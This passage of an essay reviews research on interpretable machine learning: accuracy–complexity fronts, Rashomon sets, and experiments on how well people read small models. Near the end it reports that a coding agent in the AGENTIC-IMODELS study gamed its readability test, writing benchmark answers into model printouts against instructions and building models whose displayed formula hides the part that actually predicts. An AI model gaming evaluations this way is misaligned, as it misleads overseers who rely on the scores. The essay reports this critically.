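| Diabetes, 4 connections | Glucose | 0.17 | 75.0% | 85.4% of 413 |
| Diabetes, 5 connections | Glucose, body mass index | 0.16 | 77.0% | 85.4% of 460 |

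The tumour rules are impressive for their size, but the diabetes rules are less so, because 500 of the 768 patients are negative and labelling every patient negative would already be right 65.1% of the time.

All these figures come from the networks' training data. A rule with one or two features can't overfit much to 699 patients, so the tumour rules would probably do nearly as well on new patients, but Jin and Sendhoff didn't measure that for the rules. There were also no reader tests, so the claim that these networks are the interpretable ones is based only on how short the rules look.

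The rules are exact translations only because these networks have a single hidden neuron. Such a network compares one weighted sum with a threshold, so it is a linear classifier written as a network. Exact translation fails with two hidden neurons, since h1 and h2 can have opposite effects on the output and the boundary between the classes can bend. The networks at the readable end of this front are therefore weak evidence about whether small neural networks are readable in general. They show that a search over networks will find linear rules if it can, which is useful to know but not very surprising.

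The networks that Jin and Sendhoff would pick for prediction are larger. In a separate experiment, they held out some of the data and computed how much the training error falls per added connection along the front. They suggest stopping around the point where that gain first drops to zero, because further connections risk fitting noise. They also looked at where independent runs of the search start to give different results. Together, these signs suggest 12 to 17 connections for the tumour data and 8 to 10 for diabetes. Jin and Sendhoff do not print rules for networks of those sizes.

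The other data set covers three species of iris. Its front includes two eight-connection networks with the same error and complexity, so they appear as a single point on a plot of the front. One separates the species setosa from the others by petal length and the other by petal width, and both rules work perfectly.

### A short rule that is wrong

In the diabetes data, x2 stands for the concentration of glucose in the patient's blood plasma. For the network with four connections, Jin and Sendhoff print these rules:

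> If x2 ≤ 0.83, positive.
> If x2 ≥ 0.56, negative.

These can't be the rules they scored. A patient with a glucose value of 0.7 satisfies both, so the rules classify that patient as both positive and negative. Every patient satisfies at least one rule, yet 355 patients supposedly remained undecided. The rules are also backwards. Doctors diagnose diabetes from high blood glucose, but these rules classify the patients with the highest glucose as negative.

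Swapping the two signs fixes the problem. Patients at 0.83 or above are then positive, those at 0.56 or below are negative, and those in between are undecided.

The single-threshold version has the same fault, since it classifies patients as positive if x2 ≤ 0.72 and negative otherwise. Reversing a two-class rule makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so if the reported 75.0% accuracy belongs to the unreversed rule, the printed rule would be right for about 25% of these patients. The rules that add body mass index also overlap and have their classes reversed, and both of the stricter ones end in "positive".

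Jin and Sendhoff (2009), in *Corrections to "Pareto-Based Multiobjective Machine Learning"*, report that three inequalities in the paper were wrong. Their abstract doesn't identify them. The trained networks were probably correct, and the mistake was probably made when writing up the rules. One possible cause is that an output of 1 means benign in the tumour data, where low values are a good sign, but positive in the diabetes data, where they aren't.

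This is a decent argument for short rules. Anyone who knows one fact about diabetes can find the error in seconds, though the accuracy of 75.0% does not reveal it. With a network of 30 connections, the same reader would first have to work out whether higher glucose raises or lowers the output.

The rules' brevity made the error easy to see, but they were still published with it. The error was also easier to spot because the feature was glucose. Most readers wouldn't notice a reversed rule about the thickness of the skin fold over the triceps, another feature in the same data set.

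### Many models with almost the same error

There is a serious argument that lowering error requires very little extra complexity on many data sets, although the front described so far suggests that it always requires some.

The case starts from the *Rashomon set*, which contains all models in a class whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best. Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

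> { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

where F is the class of models, L is the error on the training data and θ is the tolerance. If F consists of the four models above, the lowest error is 0.05. With θ = 0.10 the Rashomon set contains B, C and D, and with θ = 0.01 it contains only C. The set is not the same thing as the front. D is in the set although two models dominate it, and A is on the front but too inaccurate for the set.

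The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set, here three quarters or one quarter. Researchers hope that if good models are common, some will be simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr turn that hope into theorems about a simple class inside a complex one, such as linear models with a few whole-number weights inside all linear models. Suppose that at least one simple model is within γ of the best complex model on new data. Then, for an error between 0 and 1 and with probability of at least 1 − ε,

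> training error of the best simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2n )

where n is the number of training examples. For 699 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.046. That is more than the gap between the two tumour rules, so the guarantee is loose for small data sets.

It is harder to establish that a good simple model exists at all. One theorem guarantees this with high probability when the simple class is a large enough random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. Nobody picks simple models at random, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the example artificial.

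A more realistic theorem drops the random sampling but assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that the loss (the measure of error) changes smoothly as the model changes. If the Rashomon set is wide enough to contain several separate neighbourhoods of models, each neighbourhood contains a simple model that is also good. A plain count of mistakes generally does not meet the smoothness assumption, because a tiny change in a score can flip a prediction.

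Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that the conditions are hard to check, because whether a simple model exists that performs well on new data depends on errors that nobody can observe. They suggest checking indirectly, by seeing whether several standard learning methods perform about equally well on a data set without overfitting. If so, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

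They also tested 52 public data sets, making the models more complex step by step with deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials. On every data set, the lowest training error fell at first and then levelled off, after which further growth only reduced the share of models that were good.

The claim that there is no trade-off means that the front goes flat early, while the models are still small enough to read. There is still a front, since going from one feature to two improved the tumour rule from 92.4% to 96.4%.

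### Why noise favours small models

According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones on most noisy problems with tabular data, where each case is a row of measured values, but huge neural networks dominate vision and language. In a noisy problem, two cases with identical features can have different labels. For example, two defendants with the same record may behave differently after release, and no model can tell them apart. In a problem without noise, the features determine the label, as when a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

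Its author, Cynthia Rudin, came to this view partly by predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and data on cables going back to the 1880s. Neither boosting nor support vector machines did better than logistic regression. Power engineers could comment on the logistic regression models, and their comments helped Rudin's team fix the data and redefine the problem. In this case readability improved accuracy, an effect that a plot of error against complexity can't show if it holds the data fixed.

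Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose a mechanism with four steps.

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. A model with error e has a loss of 1 on a share e of the cases and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of e(1 − e). Suppose that e is 0.05 and that noise flips 20% of the labels. The measured error rises to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23, and the variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.18.
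2. Higher variance widens the possible gap between training error and error on new cases.
3. Analysts notice that gap on held-out data and switch to simpler models.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share are nearly as good as the best.

They tested the third step by adding noise to four real data sets and letting cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part of the data, choose the depth of a decision tree. The best depth fell as the noise increased. For the fourth step, they computed Rashomon ratios on 19 data sets, using trees of depth 1 to 7 or linear models with 1 to 4 features. The ratios fell as the models became more complex. They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and counted all the good trees of depth 4. On average, more noise led to more good trees.

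This is fairly good evidence that noise is associated with small models on tabular data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported mostly by experiments rather than tight bounds. They still reject the idea that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in high-stakes decisions, and that rejection seems too strong as a general statement.

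The bound behind the second step contains the variance divided by the number of examples, so more data can offset more noise. A small model that performs as well as a large one on 1,000 patients might perform worse on a million, if there are subtle patterns to learn. An overseer would have to check this for each data set.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) supports the claim for most real tabular data but notes that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct. Parity is such a case for decision trees, and no small tree can compute it accurately. If all ten-bit inputs are equally likely, any leaf that has tested fewer than ten bits is wrong half the time. A tree therefore needs more than 500 leaves to reduce the error from 50% to 25%, and more than 900 to reduce it to 5%.

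### Searching over features and their effects

Schneider and colleagues' search algorithm controls how a model uses its inputs, which counting connections doesn't do. It trains XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The search has four objectives: the AUC, the share of features used, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of effects that are non-monotone.

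Each candidate divides the features it uses into groups, and features in different groups may not interact. For the tumour data, one candidate might put cell size and bare nuclei in a group whose features may interact and may only have increasing effects. It might put clump thickness in its own group with no restriction and leave the other six features unused.

All features in a group must share the same restriction, because an interaction with an unrestricted feature could reverse an effect that was supposed to rise. The grouping simplifies the search but is somewhat coarse, because allowing age to interact with weight and weight with blood pressure also allows age to interact with blood pressure.

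The algorithm creates new candidates by copying a group of features from one parent into another and removing duplicates, or by moving features between groups at random. It ranks them by dominance and crowding distance, much as Jin and Sendhoff do. The search starts from quick statistical checks that suggest which features matter, which pairs seem to interact and which effects rise or fall.

Schneider and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of 20 data sets. One data set covers 2,534 days, with 72 measurements such as temperature for each day, and the task is to predict which days have high ozone. The run they show for it returned 16 models. Here are four of them, alongside an XGBoost model tuned only for accuracy. Feature shares are converted to counts.

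| Model | AUC | Features used | Pairs that interact | Features not restricted to a monotone effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.802 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Small | 0.872 | 6 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Small, no interactions | 0.878 | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| Most accurate in the range | 0.906 | 31 | 14.8% | 31 |
| XGBoost tuned for accuracy | 0.915 | 72 | 100% | 72 |

Models can get most of their accuracy from a fraction of the features. Five features give an AUC of 0.878, and the other 67 add less than 0.04. On the philippine data set, which has 308 features, the most accurate models from the search averaged an AUC of about 0.860 with 29% of the features, compared with 0.864 for models tuned only for accuracy, which used all of them.

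Schneider and colleagues compare whole ranges of models by their *dominated hypervolume*, the volume of all combinations of objective values that at least one model in the range matches or beats. A larger volume means a better range. Their algorithm's range had a larger volume than the pooled models from four rival methods (tuned XGBoost, a random forest, a sparse linear model and a boosted additive model). On average, its range contained a model that dominated the tuned XGBoost model in 40% of runs and the sparse linear model in 30%.

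That comparison favours the new method more than it appears to. Each rival contributed a single model, and none was tuned for simplicity. The tree-based rivals also counted as non-monotone in every feature they used, because nothing forced their effects to be monotone, even if some happened to be. However, each rival got as much computing time as the new algorithm, so the rivals together had several times as much.

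### Why there is no single front

A fairer test in the same study kept the type of model fixed and changed only the search. Schneider and colleagues gave a standard optimiser the same four objectives and XGBoost settings, but no control over feature groups. On a data set with 259 features, the grouped search reached a hypervolume of 0.918 during optimisation and the standard one reached 0.842. On a data set with four features, the grouped search reached 0.853 and the standard one reached 0.880. Because both searches used the same data, type of model and measures, at least one search in each pair missed models that it should have found.

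Jin and Sendhoff's runs show the same thing on a smaller scale. Their smallest networks were almost identical across runs, but two runs on the tumour data began to diverge above 17 connections, and two on the diabetes data above 13. An overseer given the larger networks from one run would see models that another run might have improved on.

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* replies that he was grading CART, his own method for growing trees. CART chooses one split at a time and never optimises the whole tree, so it may miss a better tree of the same size. The benchmark by Billa and colleagues only partly supports this, because its optimised trees were much smaller than the standard ones but slightly less accurate.

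Exact methods avoid the problem for small models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues used one called TreeFARMS, which lists every sparse tree within a given tolerance of the best, so premise 1 is true for those trees and those training data. But Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. For neural networks, premise 1 still depends on the unproven assumption that the search went well.

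Which models make the front also depends on the data used to estimate their error. Schneider and colleagues list 16 models as the front for the ozone data, but other models in the list dominate four of them. One of the four uses seven features and has an AUC of 0.863, while another model in the list uses six and has an AUC of 0.872, with fewer interactions and equally monotone effects. This is probably because the algorithm judged dominance by cross-validation, while the printed scores come from held-out days. Error estimates are always uncertain, so the front is too, and small differences between neighbouring models may not hold on new data.

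Changing the complexity measure can change which models are on the front. One of the iris networks sorts 91.3% of the flowers correctly using only petal width. Its 13 connections make it one of the larger models that Jin and Sendhoff discuss, but no model that uses any input has fewer features. Similarly, in the tumour examples, if the two-neuron network made fewer errors than the linear rule, it would dominate the rule by sum of squared weights but not by number of weights.

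The front also covers only the types of model included in the search, so adding a new type, whether designed by a person or an AI agent, can move the front.

An optimiser normally discards dominated models before anyone sees them, so an overseer may lose a model they would rather check. In the first example, the optimiser would discard D. Suppose D's twelve parts are tests on age and blood pressure that a doctor would recognise, while C's ten parts are unnamed ratios of laboratory values. The doctor might well prefer to check D, despite its higher error. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of 0.10 would have kept D.

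## What readers understand of smaller models

Counting a model's parts cannot show whether a doctor would really do better with D than with C; that requires studying doctors. Researchers have been testing people with small and large models since the 1990s. Their results look contradictory because the studies gave people different tasks. People do well with small models when they must work out an output, but much less well when they must notice that an output is wrong. When people only have to say which model they would accept, many pick the longer one.

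### Working out what a model will predict

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these experiments, four randomised studies with 3,800 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants priced apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with the help of a linear regression model. The model computes a weighted sum, like the linear rule for tumours, but outputs the sum itself as a price instead of using it to classify.

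Each person saw one of four versions of the model, which used either two or eight features and had either visible or hidden coefficients. The two-feature model added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom to a constant. The eight-feature model kept those numbers and used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Everyone could see all eight features of every apartment, whichever model they had.

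On ordinary apartments, the two models gave identical predictions after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model. This is the main strength of the design. In most comparisons of a small model with a large one, the two also predict differently, so it's hard to tell whether readers are reacting to the model's size or to its predictions.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom got no model. The rest practised on ten apartments, where they saw both the model's predicted price and the real one. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

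People who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were the best at guessing its output, while those who saw the coefficients of an eight-feature model did worse than even people who saw no coefficients. The order was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants, where prices were divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country.

Premise 2 therefore holds for this task. A reader can do the sum with two coefficients. For example, an apartment of 788 square feet with one bathroom gets $788,000 for its area and $350,000 for the bathroom, plus the constant. With eight coefficients the sum is tedious, and people apparently did better by extrapolating from the practice examples. But the number of coefficients may not be the only cause of the difficulty. The larger model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because it already counted bedrooms and bathrooms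 separately, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this may have confused people. A different eight-feature model might therefore have been easier to understand.

Some additions to a model affect readers more than others, but a count of features or rules weights them all equally. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied several kinds of size separately. Participants used sets of rules to choose meals or medicines for aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. They had to say what the rules recommended, whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules, or whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict. The analysis included the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions.

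The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control each kind of complexity, including the number of *concepts*, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. A rule set can define a concept once and refer to it by name, or write it out in full each time. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
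|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

One more concept slowed readers as much as five or six more lines. The effect of repetition was small enough to be chance. The effect of length passed the strict significance threshold in only one of the two settings. (The text names the meals, but the printed p-values point to the medicines.)

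Defining a named concept once and reusing it is a standard way to shorten a description, but readers were faster when the rules spelled everything out. Minimising description length may therefore slow readers down. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to make readers faster, and they suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The participants knew that accuracy came first and speed second, and the practice questions had already screened out people who couldn't do the task. Those who remained took longer with a ten-line rule set than with a two-line one, but didn't make noticeably more mistakes. The extra time matters much more to a clinician with only moments to spare than to an auditor with a week.

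The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer what-if questions than questions that asked for a recommendation, while lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds. People also got the what-if questions wrong more often.

Most older studies found that larger models slow readers down, and at least one found that they also cause mistakes. According to a review in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019), Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently as models grew, though the link was weaker in parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) found a clear relationship between size and comprehension for decision trees, using tasks such as classifying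 a case and explaining a classification.

A model's form can matter more than its size. Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, gave 66 students models from five rule-learning methods, all trained to predict which credit card holders would default. Each student made two predictions with a model from each method. The models averaged 10, 15, 17, 23 and 35 conditions, depending on the method. The smallest, from Wang's own method, took less than half as long to use as the two largest. But students were least accurate with the models that averaged 15 conditions, even though only one method produced smaller ones.

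Wang suspects that the cause is the format of those models, an ordered list of rules joined by "else if". The fourth rule applies only if the first three don't, so a reader can't interpret any rule on its own. The explanation is plausible, but two predictions per student is little evidence for ranking five methods, and the study didn't test the same rules in both formats.

Trained readers can use larger models than these. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a 31-node tree that approximated a random forest for diabetes risk, and about a rule list for the same forest. They had to say what would happen if a patient's data changed and identify groups of patients at high risk. Bastani and colleagues report that their trees were at least as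 interpretable as the alternatives. Trees and rule lists share no unit of size, so comparing them required a test with readers.

### Following a model and correcting it

Someone who can predict a model's output might use it better, relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The apartment experiments tested both.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured reliance by the gap between the model's prediction and the person's final price. On ordinary apartments, a smaller gap was better because the model was more accurate than the people. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients came no closer to their model's predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They did report trusting their model slightly more in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but in the second experiment the difference was not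 significant.

A final price close to the model's might mean that the model persuaded someone, or only that the person already agreed. The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, therefore measured the *weight of advice*:

> weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

If someone first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and settles on $1,000,000, the weight is 0.5. Adopting the model's price would make it 1. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. Labelling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

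The test of error correction relied on a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms added $1,050,000 to its predicted price, while the floor area added only $726,000. A person who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a price well below the model's.

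People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the apartment's inflated price than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No significant difference |
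| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The apartment never existed, so it had no true price, and "worse" means staying nearer to a figure that the researchers had good reason to think too high. The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model priced it more accurately than people with one. Among people with a model, those who could see the coefficients were less accurate than those who couldn't.

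Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain this mainly by information overload, in which people who are busy with coefficients fail to notice the strange apartment. They also suspect *anchoring*, the tendency to stay near a number you have already written down. In the first two experiments, people gave their own price while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who saw the two-feature model guessed its prediction accurately, but that prediction was too high, and so was their anchor. Those with a hidden model assumed that it would allow for the odd layout and guessed too low, which happened to help them when they set their own price.

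The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and removed the guessing step, so people no longer had that anchor. Showing the coefficients still did harm, but not when a message told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the overload account, and so does the third experiment, where people looked at each apartment before seeing any model.

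Still, two coefficients and a constant are not much information to overwhelm anyone. Before the first experiment, the researchers had also suggested that people may follow a model more once they understand how it makes its predictions. In one of their pilots, people who could see the two-feature model seemed to absorb its coefficients, and began to price new apartments close to the model's figure before they had seen it. Someone who has accepted $350,000 per bathroom has little reason to object when the model adds that amount three times for a three-bathroom apartment. A warning would help under either explanation, so the experiments don't settle which is right.

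This is the most worrying result about small models for an overseer. The two-feature model was about as simple as a useful model can be, and people showed they understood how to compute its output. Yet seeing how it worked made them less likely to catch a large error.

The same study also offers a point in favour of small models, though it comes from the researchers, not the participants. They invented the three-bathroom apartment by reading the coefficients, which plainly show that extra bathrooms must inflate the predicted price. They say that this would have been much harder with a black box. An auditor's work is closer to this search for inputs on which the model will fail than to pricing one apartment at a time. The reversed diabetes rule in Jin and Sendhoff's paper is a similar case. Neither is an experiment, and these studies didn't ask any outside reader to search a small model and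 a large one for faults.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also warn against generalising from one model, one housing market and lay participants to classifiers, rule lists or experts. A radiologist, for example, would presumably notice a medical case as unusual as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Still, the remedies look easy enough to adopt without waiting for more evidence. A reviewer can judge each case before seeing the model's answer, and software can flag cases that look unlike the training data.

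### Accepting or preferring a model

A reader can also understand a model and still refuse to believe it. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Igor Kononenko found in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred the explanations of a naive Bayes classifier, which gives every feature a weight and lists the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The naive Bayes classifier is the larger model on most complexity measures.

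The doctors may have been right to prefer longer explanations, because a rule that diagnoses a disease from two measurements can be accurate and still leave out most of what a doctor would want to check before acting. If one of the measurements is wrong, nothing else in the rule will reveal the error. But the doctors may just have liked explanations that resembled their own, and the review gives no evidence that they made better decisions with the longer ones.

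People's prior knowledge seems to affect which model size they prefer. According to the review, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed 100 students pairs of tree and rule models and asked which was more understandable. The students favoured the larger models on a data set called Labor, where they probably knew the subject, and the smaller ones on a data set about contact lenses, where they probably didn't. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps helped when the attributes meant something to the reader.

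If that's right, whether the simpler of two models is easier to interpret could depend on whether the reader is an outside auditor or a specialist. But this is only one study with two data sets, and people's preferences don't show how well they perform.

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that published results conflict partly because researchers use one word for several things. They distinguish *comprehensibility*, measured by how few mistakes people make when applying a model, from *plausibility*, how likely people are to accept it. Most results in favour of small models concern comprehensibility. They ran their own experiments on plausibility with online workers.

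The workers saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, and said which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its odour alone. The long rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk, a single ring and brown spores. The researchers chose pairs that covered similar numbers of examples. Outside the film data, nearly all the rules were also equally reliable, so workers who preferred the long rule weren't responding to better evidence. In the first experiment, workers made 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs.

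| Subject of the rules | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Film ratings | −0.01 (not significant) |

A positive number means workers tended to favour the longer rule. They did not significantly favour the shorter rule in any of the four subjects.

Some of this preference came from misreading "and" in the rules. In ordinary English, "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, while in a rule "and" narrows the group to people who are both. A worker who reads "and" the ordinary way will think a longer rule covers more cases. In a second experiment, the researchers added questions to the entry quiz to check for this misreading, and the share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those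 who passed, the preference for long rules disappeared for cities and shrank to 0.28 for mushrooms.

A large minority of paid readers seem to have misunderstood the most basic word in the rules, even though the rules were short, in plain English, and about familiar things. An oversight office that relies on readable rules would be wise to check that its staff read them correctly.

A third experiment used the rules about films and showed beside each one how many films it applied to and how often it was correct. One rule was correct for 52% of the 995 films it applied to, while another was correct for 53% of 55 films. The second percentage is far less reliable because it comes from so few films. Workers favoured rules with a higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect. Long rules tend to cover few cases with high accuracy, so this preference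 would push readers towards rules that might fail on new data.

The content of a rule's conditions also affects how convincing people find it. In earlier work that the review describes, people found it plausible that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They were much less convinced by a rule that required at least one music record made in the city and at least 22 companies there. Both rules separated the cities well, and both are short, so counting their conditions would barely distinguish them.

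It isn't obvious that an overseer should want a plausible model. Acceptance is useful if doctors would otherwise ignore a good tool. But an overseer must also reject bad models, and a faulty model is harder to reject when it looks convincing. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project was valuable partly because it was short and looked absurd.

### Learning a measure from the reader

If readers differ this much, an optimiser could use their feedback instead of assuming what they find interpretable. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) presents ML-PIE, a system that collects this feedback from its user while it searches for models. The models are formulas of at most 25 components. An evolutionary algorithm looks for formulas that are both accurate and interpretable, much as Jin and Sendhoff's algorithm looked for networks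 with few errors and few connections, but ML-PIE bases its second objective, interpretability, on the user's feedback.

During the search, which takes about ten minutes, the user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns to predict these choices. It receives six numbers about each formula:

- its total size
- its number of operations
- how many of the operations go beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as a logarithm
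- the longest chain of such operations, one inside another
- its number of constants
- its number of different variables

For each formula, the network makes ten predictions, with some of its neurons randomly switched off each time. If the ten differ, the prediction for that formula is uncertain, and the system shows the formula to the user. This saves clicks because the user doesn't have to judge pairs whose answer the network can already predict.

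Sixty-one engineering students tried the system on Boston house prices and German credit approval. Each student then compared personalised formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from runs that had minimised plain size, without knowing which was which. The choice of measure hardly mattered for fairly simple formulas from the middle of the range. Among more complex formulas, the students preferred the personalised ones by about 20% on the Boston data, but the size-based ones by about 7% on the German data.

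Virgolin and colleagues explain the German result by noting that even the more complex German formulas contained little besides addition, subtraction and the occasional division. When all formulas use the same few operations, counting their components captures most of the difference in how easy they are to read. The Boston formulas also contained logarithms and maximums, and counting components treats a logarithm as no more difficult than a plus sign.

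The students' learned measures also resembled each other more than they resembled plain size. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is what chance would give, two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, and a student's ranking differed from a size-based ranking by about 0.25. A few pairs of students disagreed strongly. Every student's network started from the same initial training, which may explain part of the agreement.

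Size alone is a decent measure for simple formulas and a rougher one for complicated formulas. The study doesn't support much more than that, because the students never used the formulas, so the learned measure reflects which ones they thought they could read. The example screen in the paper also shows each formula's size underneath it, which could have influenced students to choose the smaller one.

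The students also didn't know what the variables meant, because the formulas used symbols like x₄ instead of names. The Boston data include a feature about race, and the German data include one about sex. An auditor would want to see at once whether a formula used either feature, but the students couldn't have noticed. The network couldn't have learned to take this into account either, because all six of its inputs describe the formula's shape.

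### Asking a language model to read

Experiments with people are too slow for a search that tries hundreds of models, so *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) replaces the human reader with a language model. The system tells a coding agent, such as Claude Code, to invent new types of regression model, which predict numbers rather than classes. After each attempt, it scores the model's accuracy on 65 data sets and its readability on a set of test questions, and the agent tries again.

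Each readability question works as follows. The system generates data from a known function, such as three times x₀ plus two times x₁ plus some noise, and fits the model to them. The fitted model then prints a description of itself. For a simple linear model, that might be:

> y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01

A language model, GPT-4o in most of the runs, receives only this text and a question, such as what the learned model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0 (the right answer is 5.97). Other questions cover which feature matters most, how much the output changes when a feature goes up by one, or which input would produce a given output. The readability score is the share of questions the language model answers correctly.

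Singh and colleagues randomly split the 200 questions into 43 for development and 157 held out. The coding agent got feedback only on the 43. Holding out questions, like holding out patients when training a classifier, guards against models that fit only the questions they were tuned for.

The precaution was necessary because some of the agent's models printed answers to development questions as part of their descriptions, even though the agent was instructed not to write answers into its models. These models scored well on the 43 development questions and much worse on the other 157.

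The scores below come from the held-out questions. The accuracy rank is averaged over the data sets and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN is a large neural network pretrained for tabular data, and HingeEBM is one of the agent's inventions.

| Model | Readability score | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.69 | 0.60 or worse |
| TabPFN | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Tree with four leaves | 0.71 | 0.59 |
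| HingeEBM | 0.71 | 0.19 |

By these figures, HingeEBM is nearly as accurate as the neural network and as readable as a tree with four leaves. The figures alone would imply that there is hardly any trade-off between accuracy and readability.

But HingeEBM has two parts, and only one appears in its printout. That part is a sum of straight-line segments for each feature, which the program condenses into a single linear equation. The other is a boosted additive model that corrects the first part's errors whenever they are large enough.

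Singh and colleagues give an example in which the effect of x₂ has a bend. The true slope is 1.5 when x₂ is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. HingeEBM printed this equation:

> y = 1.9688·x₀ + 0.5194·x₁ + 1.5351·x₂ − 0.1190

A reader who wants the prediction for x₂ = −2, with the other features at 0, will get −3.19 from the equation. That is probably far from the model's prediction, because the true function gives −0.6 there and the hidden part of the model lets it follow the bend. The heading above the equation also wrongly calls the model ridge regression, which is an ordinary linear method.

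Holding out questions doesn't protect against this. It catches descriptions that contain memorised answers, but a simplified description can also do well on new questions if it gets most of the answers roughly right. Of the ten evolved models that the researchers examined closely, eight pair a predictor with a separately designed display. One of these, with a readability score of 0.80, uses boosted trees to make predictions in batches but displays a short formula.

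The four-leaf tree and HingeEBM get the same score, although the tree's printed description is its entire computation and HingeEBM's is a rough summary. An overseer should find this alarming. A better test would compare the printed description with the model's predictions on many realistic inputs and penalise every mismatch. This test is easy to automate and needs no language model.

The choice of examiner also affects the scores. When the newer GPT-5.4 graded the finished models, HingeEBM dropped to 0.50 and TabPFN to about zero. GPT-5.4 tended to decline to answer a question when the description didn't contain the answer, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. The two examiners still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

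When the researchers also used GPT-5.4 during the search, the best evolved models scored between 0.71 and 0.73, against 0.69 for linear regression. Many of them were variants of linear models or compact trees. With a stricter examiner, the search mostly went back to familiar designs that were little more readable than plain regression, though some were more accurate.

### From a machine reader to a human one

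Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people. The score's broad ranking of models is reassuring, since most people would also rather read a linear equation than a printout of TabPFN. But there are several reasons to doubt that the two kinds of reader agree beyond that.

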